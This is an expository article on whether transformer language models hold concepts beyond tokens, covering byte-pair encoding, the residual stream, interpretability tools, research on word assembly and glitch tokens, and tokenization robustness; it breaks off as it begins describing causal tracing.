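# Tokens and concepts inside transformer language models

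## The claim that models have tokens but no concepts, and the machinery it refers to

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. These pieces, called tokens, are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or single characters from a fixed list called the vocabulary. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given the phrase "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To produce text, a program picks one token at random in proportion to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. Most such models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers.

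A language model's inputs and outputs are all tokens, and some writers conclude that there is nothing else in between. Shanahan's *Talking about Large Language Models* (2024) describes the models as "generative mathematical models of the statistical distribution of tokens" in public text. On this account, someone who types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" is really asking which words are most likely to follow that string. A prompt about where Frodo Baggins returned to is the same kind of request, and at that level there is no difference between a real person and a fictional one.

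Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe text generation as a random walk on a graph. Each token is a node, the links between nodes have probabilities learned from data, and an answer is a path. They hold that the graph has no "attractors" corresponding to concepts, and that what looks like a concept in a model is only a statistical cluster of words that often occur together. Barenholtz, in *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, makes the point for a general audience: "No meaning stored inside. Pure relations." *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model handles strings such as "Paris" without any access to the things they name.

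### Four statements in one

Put as strongly as possible, the claim goes like this. A model is a very large function from token sequences to token probabilities, and every number it computes along the way belongs to some token's place in the sequence. "Spider" is a token, or two or three tokens, with a certain pattern of neighbours. Inside the model there is no further thing that "spider", the French "araignée" and "the eight-legged animal that spins webs" have in common, and no place where zoology stops and cookery begins. That is four statements:

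1. The model's input and output are tokens.
2. The model holds all its internal state at token positions.
3. Nothing inside the model stands for a unit other than a token.
4. The model has no separate categories for subjects.

Statements 1 and 2 are true of any ordinary text-only transformer, because engineers build it that way. There are experimental exceptions, such as the Large Concept Models that *Thinking Beyond Tokens* (2025) describes, which work on larger units. Statements 3 and 4 are about what the network has learned in training, which can't be determined from its design. They might be true, but showing that requires examining the trained network, because the fact that a model reads and writes tokens doesn't establish either one.

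Much of the research uses "concept" in a minimal sense, for whatever is common to different wordings of one thing or property, such as "spider" or "past tense". Whether that is enough to count as a concept is a philosophical dispute, and several of the writers above care more about that dispute than about the contents of the network. Shanahan, for example, mainly argues that a bare model has no beliefs. He allows that training may have produced internal mechanisms of some kind, and denies only that they could be sensitive to truth. *A Categorical Analysis* grants that models "obviously" implement systematic relationships between representations. In *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024) treat tokens as the model's basic units of meaning and its knowledge as relations between tokens, "at least at the input level". They decline to endorse a strong version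 of the "stochastic parrot" view, on which a model only stitches together likely word sequences. The full four-part claim therefore has fewer careful defenders than its popularity suggests. Quattrociocchi and colleagues come closest to defending it, but even they write that a transformer constructs "expressive internal representations of regularities", without saying which regularities.

All four statements are plainly true of a bigram model, which is a table of how often each token followed each other token in some body of text. It predicts the next token from the last one alone, so it is a walk on a graph with fixed links, and it represents nothing besides tokens.

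A transformer cannot be a table of that sort with a longer memory. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²⁶ possible sequences of just five tokens. Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Jurafsky and Martin cite, learned from over 15 trillion tokens, or 1.5 × 10¹³. Almost any long prompt is therefore new and has no entry to look up, so the probabilities have to come from a computation that treats some contexts as alike. *Beyond Epistemia* (2026) objects that the probability of the next token depends on the whole context and on representations built up over many layers, whereas the graph picture suggests fixed transitions between items in a vocabulary. The formula in Quattrociocchi and colleagues does condition on the whole context, but then every link in the graph changes its weight with every new context, and the graph no longer explains where the weights come from. To settle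 the matter, we would need to know whether the network treats contexts as alike only when they share tokens, or also when they share a subject but no tokens.

### How text becomes tokens

Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, a data compression method that *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted to words. The procedure starts from single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring symbols that occurs most often in a body of text, and joins that pair into a new symbol. It then repeats the counting and joining, and the designer chooses only how many times.

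In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) work through the six-word text "set new new renew reset renew". The starting vocabulary has seven symbols (the space and the letters e, n, r, s, t and w). Each space belongs to the word after it, and no merge may cross from one word into the next. The letter n is followed by e four times, once in each "new" and once in each "renew". The pair e and w also occurs four times, and Jurafsky and Martin break the tie by merging n and e first.

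| Merge | Pair and its count | ·new (twice) | ·renew (twice) | set (once) | ·reset (once) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | | · n e w | · r e n e w | s e t | · r e s e t |
| 1 | n + e, 4 | · ne w | · r e ne w | s e t | · r e s e t |
| 2 | ne + w, 4 | · new | · r e new | s e t | · r e s e t |
| 3 | · + r, 3 | · new | ·r e new | s e t | ·r e s e t |
| 4 | ·r + e, 3 | · new | ·re new | s e t | ·re s e t |
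| 5 | · + new, 2 | ·new | ·re new | s e t | ·re s e t |
| 6 | ·re + new, 2 | ·new | ·renew | s e t | ·re s e t |
| 7 | s + e, 2 | ·new | ·renew | se t | ·re se t |
| 8 | se + t, 2 | ·new | ·renew | set | ·re set |

After eight merges, the vocabulary has fifteen entries. To divide new text into tokens, the tokenizer splits it into characters and applies the same eight merges in the same order, regardless of the frequencies in the new text.

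After a space, "renew" is one token. At the start of a text, no space precedes the word, so the merges that need the space do not apply and "renew" becomes the three tokens r, e and new. The procedure has also produced a token, ·re, that is much like the English prefix "re-", a unit of meaning in "reset". But it produced this token by counting letters, so it also splits the new word "rest" into ·re, s and t, even though the "re" in "rest" does not mean "again".

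Real tokenizers work the same way on a larger scale. They run tens of thousands of merges, usually on bytes instead of letters so that they can encode any character, and end with vocabularies of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. In the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o, "anyhow" after a space is a single token, while "Anyhow" at the start of a sentence is two, Any and how. Words in languages with less text in the training data are split into more tokens. Jurafsky and Martin show a Spanish recipe sentence of 16 words that takes 33 tokens, with "hondo" (deep) split into h and ondo, whereas every word of the English version is a single token.

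Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, base part of their case on this. They point out that tokens do not match the smallest meaningful parts of a language, so tokenization loses even the information about which units have meaning. It also fails to separate a word's senses. The word "bat" gets the same number and vector whether it means the animal or a cricket bat.

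The input to the network is indeed only tokens, which makes the claim about concepts easier to test. If a model had nothing but tokens to work with, "anyhow" as one token and "Anyhow" as two would be unrelated items that happened to appear in similar contexts, while "bat" the animal and "bat" the club would be the same item. Anything inside the network that is shared across different tokenizations of a word, or that differs between the two meanings of "bat", must therefore come from the layers.

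### From tokens to scores

Suppose the prompt "Paris is in" makes three tokens. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps a transformer follows to process a prompt like this.

The model first looks up each token in the embedding matrix, a large table with one row for every entry in the vocabulary. The token's row is its embedding, a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. This gives three vectors, one at each position. Each vector is the starting value of a running total called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it.

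A layer does this twice. If x is the vector at some position, then

x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

and x″ goes on to the next layer. (Models also rescale the vectors before each step, and have some way of marking the order of the tokens.)

Attention is the only step that moves information from one position to another. It uses several heads that work in parallel. At the position of "in", a head compares the vector there with the vectors at "Paris", "is" and "in" itself, and turns the comparisons into three weights that sum to one. It then adds up transformed versions of the three vectors in those proportions. If the weight on "Paris" were 0.9, the vector at "in" would receive mostly a transformed copy of the vector at "Paris". Each position can receive information from itself and earlier positions, but not from later ones.

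The MLP, or feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix and puts each of the resulting numbers through a simple non-linear function. Each of these numbers corresponds to a neuron, and the function's result is that neuron's activation. (More loosely, "activations" can be any of the values inside the model as it processes a text, including the residual stream.) A neuron can be thought of as a pattern paired with an output vector. The better the incoming vector matches the pattern, the more of the output vector the layer adds to the residual stream.

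After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix, which has a column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one score, or logit, per token. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and for this prompt "France" should have a high probability. Since every component adds its output to the vector, the score for "France" is a sum of contributions from the embedding, every attention head and every MLP, and researchers can calculate each contribution.

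So all of the state sits at token positions. The weights, which are the fixed numbers that training produced, do not sit at positions and are the same for every text. The position of a vector does not determine everything it contains. Recording which of 200,000 tokens is at a position takes less than 18 bits, and a vector of several thousand numbers can hold much more. From the first layer on, the vector at the position of "in" can contain information about Paris.

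Hattiangadi and Schoubye's example sentence is "A bat is stuck in the window". They are right that, in every layer, the vector at "bat" is the same whichever bat the speaker means, because the model has only "A" and "bat" to go on at that position. But if a paragraph about a cricket match comes first, attention can bring some of it into the vector at "bat" in the first layer. The later vectors can therefore differ with the context even though the embedding stays the same. Researchers have to measure whether a trained model uses this to distinguish the two meanings.

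They also argue that a transformer has no way of knowing whether its vectors encode language, amino acid sequences or the brain activity of a fish, because the same design works on all of them. That is true of the design before training. But training on proteins and training on web text produce very different weights, and whether the weights trained on web text distinguish subjects such as computer code and case law is a factual question.

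### Ways of looking inside

Researchers who go looking for concepts rely on a handful of tools.

Researchers usually look for a concept along a *direction*, a line in the space of activations. How far a vector extends along the line can measure how strongly some property is present. The best-known example predates the transformer. In the word vectors that Mikolov and colleagues trained in 2013, subtracting "Spain" from "Madrid" and adding "France" gives a vector close to "Paris", so the step from a country to its capital is roughly the same each time. A single neuron is a special case, a direction that coincides with one unit. Ferrando and colleagues report that in most cases a neuron responds to several apparently unrelated kinds of input.

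A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations. To look for sentiment, they run the model on sentences labelled positive or negative, collect the vectors from some layer, train the probe to tell the two groups apart, and test it on new sentences. A linear probe also gives the direction that best separates the groups. A capable probe may learn the task itself instead of finding the answer in the activations, so researchers commonly repeat the training with scrambled labels as a check. Even a good score shows only that a probe can extract the information from the activations, because the model's later layers may not use it.

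*Activation patching* addresses that weakness by changing the computation. The researcher runs the model on "Paris is in" and stores an activation, such as the output of one MLP, then runs the model on "Rome is in" and overwrites the matching activation with the stored one. In the primer's illustration, the prediction flips from "Italy" to "France". This flip shows that the patched activation affects the answer, which no probe can show. However, a crude replacement, such as setting the activation to zero or adding noise, can push the network into a state that no real text would produce. Other components also sometimes compensate for the damage, so a part that matters can appear to have no effect.

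The *logit lens* is the simplest of the four. It takes the residual stream from an intermediate layer, skips the remaining layers, and multiplies by the unembedding matrix, the model's final step. The result is a ranked list of tokens that roughly shows what the model would predict if it stopped there. On some models the list is implausible, so researchers have trained small correction steps to apply before the unembedding. The lens outputs only tokens, whatever the activation holds, so someone who sees only these lists could easily conclude that activations contain nothing but tokens.

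### The objective and the mechanism

Much of the appeal of "it only predicts the next token" comes from confusing what training rewards with how the network achieves it.

In the main phase of training, the network gets a stretch of real text and is scored on the probability it gave to the token that came next. The penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. In the example from Jurafsky and Martin, if the next word is "all", which had a probability of 0.44, the penalty is about 0.82; if it is "that", with a probability of 0.08, the penalty is about 2.53. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Chatbots are also trained on instructions and on ratings of their answers, so next-token prediction is only part of their training objective.

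The penalty depends only on the output, so two networks that produce the same probabilities get the same score, however they computed them. Another of the textbook's examples is "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by", where the missing word is "flowers". A network could do well because those words often occur near "flowers", or because it represents all three as members of one kind. A low penalty is consistent with either explanation. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, makes this point using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and the procedure it uses to compute it. Kelly writes that a description of what a system computes "says almost nothing about the algorithm."

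*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares training to evolution. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a sum is not thinking about either. Similarly, a model trained to predict tokens need not contain only tokens. The comparison doesn't establish that a model contains concepts, since a bigram table is also fitted to predict the next token and has none.

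The post's other example is stronger evidence. Researchers at Anthropic studied how the company's model Claude predicts where a line of text will break, which is a case of next-token prediction because the line break is itself a token. They found that the model keeps track of how many characters the current line already has. It represents the count as a position along a curve, a kind of helix in a six-dimensional space, and compares it with other quantities by something like a rotation. No token means "the forty-third character of this line", so the model is representing something other than a token, and it learned to do so because this helps it predict tokens. A character count is very different from the concept of a spider, but it is enough to refute the claim that models can't represent anything except tokens.

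There is also a theoretical reason to expect models to represent concepts. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) treats a concept as a hidden variable with a limited number of values, such as tense or topic, and assumes that text arises from a combination of these variables. From this it derives that a network trained to predict the next token will have activations that are approximately a linear mixture of terms, one for each variable, where each term consists of the log probabilities of the variable's values given the text so far. In other words, if a network predicts such text well, its activations will combine running estimates of tense, topic and the other variables in one vector. The derivation depends on the assumption about how text arises, which may not hold for real language.

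Behavioural tests also provide some evidence. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) gave models tasks resembling small invented languages, with rules they would not have encountered in training. It concluded that the models used relationships between the meanings of verbs, which are more abstract than patterns of which tokens occur together. Such tests can make the token-only view seem less plausible, but they can't show what the network contains because they don't examine its internals.

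### How distinct is distinct?

People who say that models have no concepts often mean that a network contains no separate *object* for a concept. Even if researchers find something in the network that "spider" and "araignée" share, it might be a poor example of such an object. Tokens are the standard for comparison. Each token has its own row of the embedding matrix, an engineer can overwrite that row without changing the others, and the token is either present or absent at any position. Each of these three properties can be turned into a test for a concept.

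**Does the concept have its own part of the network?** Chess would pass this test if some neuron responded only to text about chess and no other part of the network dealt with chess. It would fail if that neuron also responded to Korean recipes and legal citations, or if the model recognised chess only through a pattern spread over thousands of neurons.

**Can it be changed without changing others?** Ferrando and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers found a direction for sentiment and subtracted a multiple of it from the residual stream, after which the model wrote text with the opposite sentiment. Sentiment would pass this test if a glowing film review became a scathing one about the same film, in the same tense and language. In the simplest case, where the unit vectors u and v represent two concepts, adding α times u shifts the reading along v by α times their dot product,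 which is zero if they are at right angles and half of α if they are 60 degrees apart. Real cases need more judgement, because some changes *ought* to spread. A model that has been made to place Paris in Italy should also change its answer about the local currency before the euro. The experimenter therefore has to say beforehand which other answers should change.

**Is it all-or-none?** Being inside quotation marks would pass this test if the activations formed two separate groups, one for inside and one for outside, with nothing in between. Claude's character count fails because the model represents it as a position on a continuous curve. Size would presumably fail too, if "big" and "enormous" were nearer and farther points on one line.

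A concept can pass one of these tests and fail another. A sentiment direction spread across many neurons has no dedicated part of the network and varies by degree, but an experimenter may still be able to strengthen or weaken it without changing the film, the tense or the language.

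## How a model assembles words from tokens

The tokenizer of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, splits "northeastern" into n, ort, he and astern, none of which means north or east. It splits "Hawaii" into two tokens but "hawaii" into four. Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) that such splits have few visible effects on what large models can do. A model can apparently retrieve what it has learned about Hawaii from either set of tokens, so it must combine the tokens at some point. Researchers call this process *detokenization*.

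Each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so a word's last token is the first place where the model can represent the whole word. In "northeastern", which is split into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", that token is "astern". Roughly, attention in the first few layers carries information from the first three tokens to the position of "astern", where an MLP combines it with the vector for "astern". A few layers later, the vector at that position represents the whole word instead of its final piece. Researchers have tested each part of this description, mostly on models with fewer than ten billion weights.

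### The whole word at the last token

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, gave the first full account of detokenization. They first tested whether Llama 2 7B distinguishes words from non-words. From 10,000 English words of two to four tokens, they made non-words by shuffling tokens between words while keeping each token in its usual position, so that the "ing" of "directing" still came at the end. They then took the vector at the last token of each item and classified it as a word or non-word using its four nearest neighbours among labelled vectors. The classifier did little better than chance in the first layers. Its accuracy rose between layers 2 and 6 and reached 89% at layer 13 of 32.

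Token statistics alone could explain this result, since the tokens of a real word often occur together and those of a non-word don't. To check this, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the test one token earlier, in words of at least three tokens. The opening tokens of a word often occur together too, but accuracy there was only 61%. This control isn't conclusive, because the model has not yet processed the word's ending at that point and so has less information. A signal meaning "this complete sequence is familiar" would also produce a high score at the last token and a low one just before it. The stronger experiments test whether the vector at the last token identifies the particular word.

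In one experiment, the researchers took words that are single tokens, such as "cats", and fed them to the model in two to five pieces, such as "ca" and "ts". Using a version of the logit lens, they then found the entry in the embedding matrix closest to the vector at the last piece. The closest entry was the original word more than 80% of the time at layer 15, and in at least one layer for 93.2% of the words. Counting a match at any of 32 layers gives more chances for a lucky one, but the vocabulary has 32,000 entries, so luck can't explain much of the result. When the pieces came from a typing error instead, the closest entry was the correctly spelt word about 40% of the time.

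A word like "unhappiness", which the tokenizer cuts into un, h and appiness, has no single vocabulary entry to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues instead took the vector at appiness and inserted it into a new prompt, "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", in place of the embedding of X. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input in training. For 22.6% of the multi-token words, no layer's vector worked. Those words may be missing from what Kaplan and colleagues call the model's *inner lexicon*, the set of words it recognises whether or not the tokenizer has an entry for them, or the prompt may have failed to bring them out.

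A single vector that makes the model write "un", "h", "appiness" stands for a word that isn't in the vocabulary, so a model can represent units other than tokens. This doesn't yet show that the model has a concept, because the vector might record only a string of letters. In a further experiment, the experimenters split the names of countries in two and asked for the capitals, and the model answered correctly 88% of the time. Accuracy fell to 41% when they removed the MLP outputs that matched the country's name, which occurred in only about 5% of layers, and to 74% when they removed the same number of MLP outputs at random. The model therefore seems to use the assembled name to retrieve the capital, which suggests that such vectors record more than letters.

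The vectors a model assembles at a word's last token can also serve as new vocabulary entries. Kaplan and colleagues mapped them into the embedding and unembedding matrices, trained a small correction for the new entries, and left the other weights unchanged. On Wikipedia text, the enlarged model predicted the next token correctly 51.9% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the original. Accuracy was 47.3% when they instead made the new entries by averaging the embeddings of each word's pieces, so the assembled vectors are evidently more useful than those averages.

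### What happens to the pieces

If the vector at "astern" comes to represent "northeastern", it might no longer encode which token was there. Feucht and colleagues tested for this by training linear probes to identify the token at a position, or one of its neighbours, from the vector at that position. They ran the probes on 5,063 factual prompts that Llama 2 7B completed correctly. At the last token of a name such as "Star Wars", accuracy fell sharply in the early layers, both for "Wars" itself and for the tokens before it. Accuracy did not drop this way at other positions, including "Star". They found the same pattern at the ends of about 80,000 multi-token words in Wikipedia articles, and again in Llama 3 8B.

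They call this *token erasure*. If a vector only recorded a token and its surroundings, it would be odd for the record to fade specifically at the ends of words and names. But "erasure" may be too strong a word, since a linear probe can fail when the information is still present in a form the probe wasn't trained to detect. In the repetition experiment, vectors from layers 5 to 7 still made the model write out every piece of the word. Presumably the model can recover the pieces from the word, much as a person can spell "northeastern" without keeping each letter in mind.

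Feucht and colleagues also tried to use erasure to list a model's inner vocabulary. They gave a high score to any sequence whose tokens became harder to identify within its boundaries but not outside them. From 500 Wikipedia articles, this method produced about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 7B, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or names. It missed more than 98% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3 8B, only 5% of the sequences were words or names, though some of the rest were phrases such as "gold medalists". Erasure is therefore clear on average but a poor test of whether a model treats a particular sequence as a unit. The study also covered only the Llama family, and only names that the models had already learned.

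### What attention carries and what the MLP adds

Any signal from ca to ts has to travel by attention. Kaplan and colleagues studied 5,571 two-token words and found that attention from the second piece to the first was strong in the first two or three layers, then fell by up to 90%. Single-token words also attended to the token before them, but less than two-token words did in early layers and more in later ones. This fits a process that first gathers the pieces and then makes little further use of them. However, attention weights don't show what the signal contains or whether it matters.

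In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching to study how models assemble words from tokens. They, too, artificially split words that are normally single tokens, so that they could compare each split word with its single-token version. They measured *canonicity*, the cosine similarity between the vector at the last piece of the split word and the vector at the whole word, both taken at the second-to-last layer. A value of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. When canonicity was higher, the model's most likely next token was more often the same as for the whole word. The two matched 78% of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity and 24% of the time in the lowest fifth.

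They then paired splits that work with splits that don't, choosing pairs that share one piece:

| Pieces in common | Split that works | Split that fails | Gap closed by patching attention | Gap closed by patching the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last | po + or (0.91) | err + or (0.48) | 53% | 28% at most |
| The first | fo + lder (0.94) | fo + od (0.51) | 1% | 53% |

The numbers in brackets are the canonicity of the example, while the percentages are averages over more than 6,000 pairs of each kind. In po + or and err + or, the last position starts with the same vector for "or", so any difference in the results must come from the first piece through attention. The researchers therefore copied the attention output at "or" from the successful run into the failed one, in the model's second layer (Layer 1 in their numbering, which starts from zero). The failed run then moved towards "poor",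 although its input still spelt "error". Average similarity to the other run's word rose from 0.44 to 0.69, which is 53% of the way to the successful split's own score of 0.91. The model's most likely next token was now the one that follows the whole word in 27.6% of cases, up from 3.5%. Patching in the attention output from an unrelated word had almost no effect on this rate.

The pairs fo + lder and fo + od share a first piece, so attention delivers almost the same signal in both runs, and patching it has no effect. Patching the MLP output of the same layer closes 53% of the gap. The two figures come from different sets of pairs, so they can't be added together to account for the whole process. But they do distinguish the role of attention, which brings in something specific to the first piece, from that of the MLP, which combines it with the last piece.

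Early attention passes information between neighbouring words in any text, so this result might have been unrelated to assembling words. As a control, Busigin and Pinter applied the same patch to ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat". There is no single token for "the cat", so they compared each patched run with the run that supplied the patch. By this measure, the patch closed 6.2% of the gap for ordinary word pairs and 50.8% for split words.

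Most of the attention signal comes from three heads, and the vectors they write point only very slightly towards the word's embedding, with an average cosine similarity of 0.053. The MLP therefore still has to produce the word's representation, and there are two accounts of how it does so. In the simpler one, it works like a dictionary, in which the pieces po and or match a stored entry and the MLP adds the vector for "poor". Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLPs as retrieving words, and they have some evidence. After they split words such as "eating" into eat and ing, removing the few MLP outputs that matched the full word reduced its recovery from 85% to 18%.

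Busigin and Pinter argue against a strict version of this by multiplying the MLP's output by a factor α before it joins the residual stream:

x″ = x′ + α · MLP(x′)

The MLP contributes nothing when α is 0 and works normally when α is 1. Canonicity rose steadily from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1, then declined at higher values. If the model either retrieved a word or failed to, canonicity should have stayed low and then jumped. The paper concludes that the MLP composes the word continuously rather than looking it up.

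This goes a little further than the experiment allows. The factor α scales the MLP's output after any lookup has taken place. If the MLP had fetched a stored vector for "poor", setting α to 0.5 would halve that vector, and later layers might well respond smoothly. A sharper test would be to vary the MLP's *input* gradually and look for a jump in its output. The result does show that the rest of the network uses this contribution by degrees. The value of 0.78 with the MLP switched off also shows that the word doesn't depend on a single entry in one layer. Kaplan and colleagues call their lexicon "soft" because it combines several vectors and may hold a word in more than one layer. Whether or not the MLP performs a lookup, an assembled word is not all-or-none in the way a token is.

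How well a model assembles a word also depends on where the word is split. Given "advanced" as ad + vanced, Llama 2 7B predicts continuations such as "technology", much as it does for the whole word. Given advance + d, it predicts "raft" and "iet", as if the d were the start of "draft" or "diet". Similarly, the model handles sh + own well but continues show + n with "ights". Hattiangadi and Schoubye objected that tokens don't match the meaningful parts of words, but in these examples the model does worse when they do match. A plausible reason is that "vanced" hardly occurs outside "advanced", whereas many words begin with d. These examples are among the most extreme.

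Longer words take a few more layers to assemble. The vector at the last position carries 80% of the information needed to represent a two-piece word after the third layer, and a six-piece word after the seventh. Some of this information passes through the middle positions. When the researchers corrupted all the middle positions at once, canonicity fell by up to 9% in three-piece words and 21% in five-piece words.

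Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour in all twelve models they examined, which came from eight families. The number of layers needed varied with how a model marks the order of its tokens. Models that encode the distance between tokens by rotating vectors needed one to five layers, while models with a learned vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. The researchers suggest that relative distances make it easier for a head to pick out "the token just before this one", but they have not tested this. The study included no model larger than 7.1 billion weights and, more importantly, no words that the tokenizer normally splits. Rare words, technical terms and most names come in pieces and have no whole version for comparison, so whether the same mechanism handles them is still unknown.

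### The same text, cut differently

Researchers can also test detokenization without examining the model's internals. A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. The word "cat" could be split into c + at, or into three letters. If models are good at assembling words, they should still perform well on these unfamiliar sequences.

Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Broken Tokens?* on 20 benchmarks with three instruction-tuned models. Instruction tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant by training it further on instructions and responses.

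| Model | Score kept with random cuts | Score kept with one token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

The percentages somewhat overstate how well the weaker models did, because many of the benchmarks are multiple-choice. On one set of science questions, random cuts reduced OLMo 2's score from 77.0 to 39.6, about half the original, but guessing among four answers would already give about 25. Qwen's score fell only from 86.4 to 84.6 on the same questions, which would be very unlikely if it depended on familiar token sequences.

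Models do much worse before instruction tuning. Given a prompt split into single characters, they produce garbled text with words like "haviin". Zheng and colleagues tested whether such models fail to recognise the words. They had Llama 3.1 8B repeat words split into unusual tokens, and it succeeded 90.8% of the time before instruction tuning and 92.0% after. They then showed it a correctly spelt word split this way next to a misspelt one and asked which was misspelt. It answered correctly 48.2% of the time before tuning and 55.8% after, where chance is 50%. Both versions recover the word but can't tell an unusual split from a spelling mistake. Before tuning, the model tends to continue in the same apparently misspelt style, while afterwards it answers fluently.

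These results are for English. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, ran similar tests in 27 languages. With random cuts, Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9% of its score and Qwen3 8B lost 11.4%, while the loss for Llama 3.1 8B was about 24%. Unusual cuts generally split a text into more tokens. To test whether this explained the whole loss, they repeated one benchmark with cuts that kept the number of tokens within 5% of normal, and most of the loss remained. Scores fell more in languages that the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces.

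They also tested whether the cut affects how a model represents a whole sentence. They took the vector at the sentence's last token and searched for the closest vector among sentences in another language, which should belong to the translation. Unusual cuts reduced the success rate in all three models, so some effect of the token boundaries lasts to the end of the sentence. The effect may be smaller in larger models. On question answering across languages, the loss fell from 14.6% in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights to 10.8% in one with 14 billion.

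### Under-trained tokens

A string can also cause trouble by being a single token. Developers often build the tokenizer from one body of text and train the model on another. A username that is frequent in the tokenizer's text may get its own token but rarely appear in the model's training data, so its embedding stays close to its initial value. The best-known case is " SolidGoldMagikarp", with a leading space. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) looked for tokens whose embeddings suggested under-training, then prompted the model to repeat each one. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model gave it a probability below 1% when asked to repeat it. Typically, between 0.1% and 1% of a vocabulary was under-trained by this test. GPT-J 6B, which uses the tokenizer of the older GPT-2, had 200 confirmed cases, while GPT-NeoX 20B, which was trained on the same dataset as its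 tokenizer, had 10.

A model can therefore do little with a token until it has learned something about it in training. If the model knows the smaller pieces of the token's string, splitting the string into those pieces should help. Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, tested this on ten open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, using a much broader definition of a faulty token. They asked each model to repeat every token in its vocabulary, spell it and count its characters, and called a token faulty if the model failed any of the three tasks. By this definition, between 12% and 20% of each model's vocabulary was faulty.

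One example is "fortawesome", the name of an icon library. A model that received it as a single token described a game about building forts, but it answered correctly when the name was written "fort awesome", with a space. Tang and colleagues searched for a better way to cut each faulty token, without changing the text or the model, and this repaired 85% of them on average. In three of the models, undoing just the tokenizer's last merge repaired only 38% to 44%, and cutting the tokens into characters did no better unless the researchers allowed very long sequences. As with ad + vanced and advance + d, only some cuts lead the model to the word.

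They also name Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 among the models with faulty tokens. But the post they cite, *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, is about a prompt that reads "see the below" and then breaks off. Its writer thinks the model fills in what seems to be missing, which is unrelated to under-trained tokens.

### Spelling and counting letters

People often cite models' miscounting of letters in words like "strawberry" as evidence that they "only see tokens". A token's number doesn't contain its letters, so a model can know how the token is spelt only if it learned this in training. Zheng and colleagues recount one explanation of why it would, which is that learning how tokens are spelt is a general way to connect related words that have no token in common. For example, GPT-2's tokenizer has "dictionary" as one token but splits "dictionaries" into "diction" and "aries".

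Models learn a good deal of spelling but have trouble using it. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that they can easily write a word out letter by letter, yet struggle to insert, delete or extract a single letter. It also identifies a "breakthrough" layer where knowledge of a token's characters becomes detectable. Earlier studies cited by Zheng and colleagues found character information in the embeddings, especially in larger models, so it isn't clear how early this information is available. Ordinary embeddings still seem to lack some useful information about characters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that adding such information to each token's embedding improved models of several sizes, even on benchmarks that mostly have no obvious connection to spelling.

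Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B words split into one token per letter and asked how often the most common letter occurred in each. Accuracy rose from 66.5% with the usual tokens to 73.5%. Token boundaries were therefore part of the problem, but the model still got more than a quarter of the answers wrong, so much of the difficulty lies in the counting. Boundaries mattered more in arithmetic. The tokenizer groups the digits of a long number in threes from the left, so 1,000,000 becomes 100, 000 and 0. When the researchers grouped the digits from the right, as people do with commas, accuracy on ten-digit sums rose from 36.5% to 70.2%.

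Newer models are better at spelling than the strawberry example suggests. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B could repeat, spell and give the length of 88% of the 248,320 entries in its vocabulary, many of which aren't words. It did this with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. With reasoning on, a model can write a word out with one token per letter and then count the letters.

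## Where in a text the model stores a concept

A transformer stores everything it computes at some token's position, but the vector at a position can represent more than the token there. During detokenization, for example, the vector at "astern" comes to represent "northeastern". This effect grows in later layers, where the vector at the end of a name can hold facts about the thing it names, and the vector at a full stop can hold most of a sentence.

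### From a name to a fact

GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The prompt doesn't mention Seattle, so the model must bring it in from its weights, at some layer and some position. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, searched for that place with a form of activation patching called *causal tracing*. It takes three runs:

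1. The model processes the prompt normally, and the researchers store every activation.
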